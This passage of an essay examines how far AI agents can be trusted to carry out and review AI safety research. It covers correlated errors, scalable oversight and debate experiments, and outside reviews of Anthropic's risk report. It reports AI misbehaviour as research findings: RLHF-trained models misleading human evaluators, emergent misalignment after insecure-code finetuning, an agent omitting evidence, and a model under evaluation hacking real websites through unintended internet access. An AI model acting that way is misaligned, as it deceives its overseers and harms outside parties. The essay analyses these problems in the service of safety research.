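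Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, without numbers, in which all ten papers rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and that if it is, all ten studies come out favourable whatever the model is like. If the theory is true, a safe model always gets a favourable result and an unsafe one gets it half the time. The probability of ten favourable results is then

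- for a safe model: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1;
- for an unsafe model: 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

If we start from even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. That is roughly 90 times the first figure, even though none of the ten studies contained a mistake.

| Favourable evidence | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance it is unsafe, with a 10% chance that the shared theory is false |
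|---|---|---|
| 5 studies | 3% | 11.4% |
| 10 studies | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 studies | 0.0001% | 9.1% |
| 10 studies, plus one that doesn't use the theory | 0.05% | 4.8% |

Ten more studies of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while one study that doesn't depend on the theory nearly halves it. An AI that can write a hundred papers in a week is therefore much less useful here than one would expect from its output, unless it can find different kinds of evidence.

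The 9% figure depends on what results the studies would give if the theory were false. If the results would be random, ten favourable ones in a row would be a rare coincidence, and the figure would stay near 0.1%. If the developer had already seen the results and still thought there was a 10% chance that they were worthless, it would be about 5%. The figure would be higher if, when the theory is true, a safe model passed each study only 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40%. Ten passes out of ten would then be evidence that the theory is false, and the chance that the model is unsafe would be about 34%.

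Anthropic's assessment relies on a shared assumption of this kind. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to work out a plan without revealing it in their written reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic thought its arguments probably supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it was uncertain. This is a rough version of the correction in the example.

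Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to three sources: agents with the same weights and training, reviewers with the same biases, and studies with the same methods. Some of these links are obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique for examining a model. Others are hard to find even by comparing papers in pairs. For example, if someone tosses two coins and then lays a third heads up if they match and tails up if they don't, any two of the three coins look independent, but any two determine the third.

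The developer could ask an agent to pick a few decisive studies so that there is less to combine. But then the assessment depends on the agent's judgement about which studies matter, and that judgement is just as hard to check.

### Errors that reviewers miss

People make all these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-produced research may be harder to find, though some of their reasons have much stronger evidence than others.

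*Optimisation pressure* has the most direct support. If developers train an agent on reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had a few minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems, which a model wrote before and after it was trained on human feedback. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. The researchers could count these errors only because they had the correct answers.

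There is also good evidence that different AI systems make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model would presumably agree even more often. A laboratory that uses one model to write its research and another to review it may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

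The sheer volume of AI research is a simpler problem, since reviewers with more to read will have less time for each paper.

The other two reasons are mostly conjecture. The first is that agents will make mistakes no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under examination can tell that it is being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent might give away a test through clues no reviewer would think to check. This is plausible, but some mistakes may be easier to spot because they are strange. The second reason is that a solution for superintelligence may involve arguments people can't follow at all. This can't be tested with today's systems.

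AI agents make errors in safety work. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the records, and it repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and was overconfident. The investigators noticed these problems, so the case is better evidence that such errors happen than that people miss them.

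Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could contain more errors after human review than human research does. AI reviewers might also catch mistakes that people have missed for years, as AI systems did in the physics answer key and the classification of finite simple groups. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the AI can demonstrate the mistakes it finds.

### Errors that only deployment reveals

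Science has progressed despite many bad judgements. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 failed to detect it, and Einstein's theory of 1905 did not need it. Physicists did not have to be right about the ether the first time, because the mistake did little harm while it lasted.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a dangerous model, and the first clear evidence of the error may be a catastrophe.

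So far, companies have had time to correct their errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an error that lasted 11 months. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, along with the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its February risk report had left out those platforms, so Anthropic raised the report's risk rating from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely.

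Mowshowitz cites another case, in which a model under evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

These cases are evidence for both sides. Iteration worked, and the second rating was better than the first. But the errors lasted for months inside a company that was looking for such errors, and Anthropic had time to correct them only because they did little damage. Developers can get more of this safe feedback by testing weaker models and by using new ones internally, under close monitoring, before release. The feedback becomes less useful if a stronger model fails in ways that weaker ones couldn't.

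### Training on tasks with known answers

If people can't reliably mark safety assessments, they might train an AI on related tasks that they can mark and hope that its skill carries over. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued for this kind of handover in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), one of the proposals on which Bowkis and colleagues base their sketch. In his view, developers can leave the problem of aligning a superintelligence to AI agents, provided those agents are at least as capable and trustworthy as the human experts they would replace.

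On this view, developers can test whether an agent is trustworthy by giving it work they can check. An agent that weighs evidence fairly in a hundred such cases has probably learned to weigh evidence, and it would need some reason to stop in the next case. People reason the same way when they trust a physicist with an unsolved problem because of her record on solved ones.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a possible case in which an agent's true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, but it trains by predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Both tasks require an understanding of how models behave, so practice at prediction may help the agent design experiments. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will become very good at predicting the results of poor tests. To find out whether the skill carried over, someone would have to grade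 the agent's experiments, and the reason to train on predictions was that people couldn't do this grading reliably.

Some results are encouraging. Peter Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The best method from the weak-to-strong study also carried over from chat to mathematics. But a related method produced no clear gain on a production model, and Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

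Training can also unexpectedly change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The code was the same in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the code could not have predicted the difference.

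Developers could learn to predict better when an agent's conclusions can be trusted. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and comparing the agents' conclusions with what the researchers found. Another option is to have non-experts supervise an AI on questions that experts can mark. Good results would make it more reasonable to trust an agent on similar questions. But somebody already knows the answer to every question in these tests. That may not be true when an agent assesses a model more capable than any person, so good results may not show that its assessment can be trusted.

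### Critique and debate

Scalable oversight tries to help people judge the task itself better. As in Leike's example of bugs in code, an AI critic can point to a possible flaw in a safety argument. A person can then check whether the flaw reported in, say, step 412 is real, instead of judging whether the whole argument is sound. The argument may still be flawed even if the critic finds nothing.

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a defender. Suppose a safety argument has 1,000 steps. The defender divides it into ten parts and summarises what each establishes. The critic picks the part it thinks is wrong, and the defender divides that part into ten. After three rounds, a human judge has one step to check. If that step is wrong, the argument fails. The judge needs to understand only that step, provided the critic can find the fault and the defender can't hide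 it.

A fault can also be hard for both sides to find. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments with so many steps that both debaters could know the conclusion was wrong without being able to locate the mistake. In prover-estimator debate, a version of debate from a 2025 paper Irving co-wrote, one AI assigns probabilities to the steps and the other challenges them. An honest debater can provably win without needing far more computing power than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

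Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that in early trials with reading-comprehension questions, debate often made judges no more accurate than simpler methods did. In the 2026 study, the AI systems cooperate to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simple points that a weaker judge can verify.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Some judges heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, while others talked to a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong side. Debate made judges 10% more accurate overall than the single adviser did.

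*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before a debate, so that what they already knew would not be counted as a benefit of debating. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61%, a statistically significant gain. These percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the experiment may have been quite small. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%. The researchers describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical support for that claim. Even after the debates, human judges were wrong about two times in five, which is far too often for deciding whether to release a dangerous model. The weaker AI judges did not correct themselves, which is a problem for any plan to replace human judges with cheaper models.

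Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and rated both on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. These were the overseer's success rates against an opponent 400 points stronger:

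| Game | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden players | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that success fell in all four games as the opponent grew stronger. The paper uses debate to produce the rewards for training a stronger model, which is close to what an automated safety researcher would need. It also cites earlier work in which larger models became better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so a better critic doesn't guarantee easier oversight.

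### Combining the judge's answers

The experiments with human judges used questions with known answers, so each judgment was either right or wrong. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities. If every step of a mathematical argument is correct, so is the conclusion, and a judge only needs to check the disputed step. But a judge can be right about every part of a safety assessment and still not know how likely the model is to be safe.

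Suppose four tests each have a 10% chance of missing an unsafe model, and debate has established all four figures exactly. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all four miss the model is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If they always fail together, it is 10%. If at least one test always catches the model, it is zero. The four figures are consistent with all three answers, so the judge also needs to know how the failures are related.

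A critic could help by naming an assumption that two studies share, and people could often confirm it by reading both. They would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false, and experts may disagree about that after any amount of debate. They would also have to worry about shared assumptions that no critic had named. Bowkis and three colleagues, including Irving, who proposed debate, conclude that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory answer to this.

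They suggest some places to start. One is the kind of network that engineers sometimes draw when certifying dangerous equipment, which shows which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. Another is to have an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture what the collection established. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People would then have less to read and fewer links to trace. However, if all the original papers shared a false theory, the best short summary would share it too.

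### Outside reviews of a real assessment

In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the company's own risk assessment and gave it access to internal documents, code and Slack channels. The review took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that Claude began by declaring its conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some evaluations had leaked into the training data, and that Anthropic should have published a summary of one important incident instead of redacting it completely.

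Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Staff could check them against the company's own records, so this part of the review worked as critique is supposed to. Staff had no similar way to check the words "largely faithful". A reviewer related to the models it assesses may also share their blind spots, and declaring the conflict of interest doesn't remove them.

Human outsiders also reviewed the report. One question was how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to notice problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had agreed with the February report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate, partly because staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate. In August, Anthropic wrote that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters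 because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for observed or expected progress that is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

METR's reviewers could read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

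Nobody could have found this discrepancy without access to the private figures, since the public report's "less than two" was literally consistent with 1.97. The report described the company as of 15 July, but METR did not publish its review until 5 November. Between those dates, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI, and relied on the August report for its overall rating of misalignment risk.

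METR also made its own estimate, based on 11 weeks of work by a small team that examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Unreleased models made a large difference, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read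 METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it.

Even with this access, METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as METR would have had to trust Anthropic's without this access. It is also far easier to measure the speed of progress on well-specified tasks than to determine whether a model has a hidden goal.

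The outside reviewers had less evidence on that harder question. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review for METR was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. They could look for gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but they had no records of their own to search for evidence Anthropic had left out.
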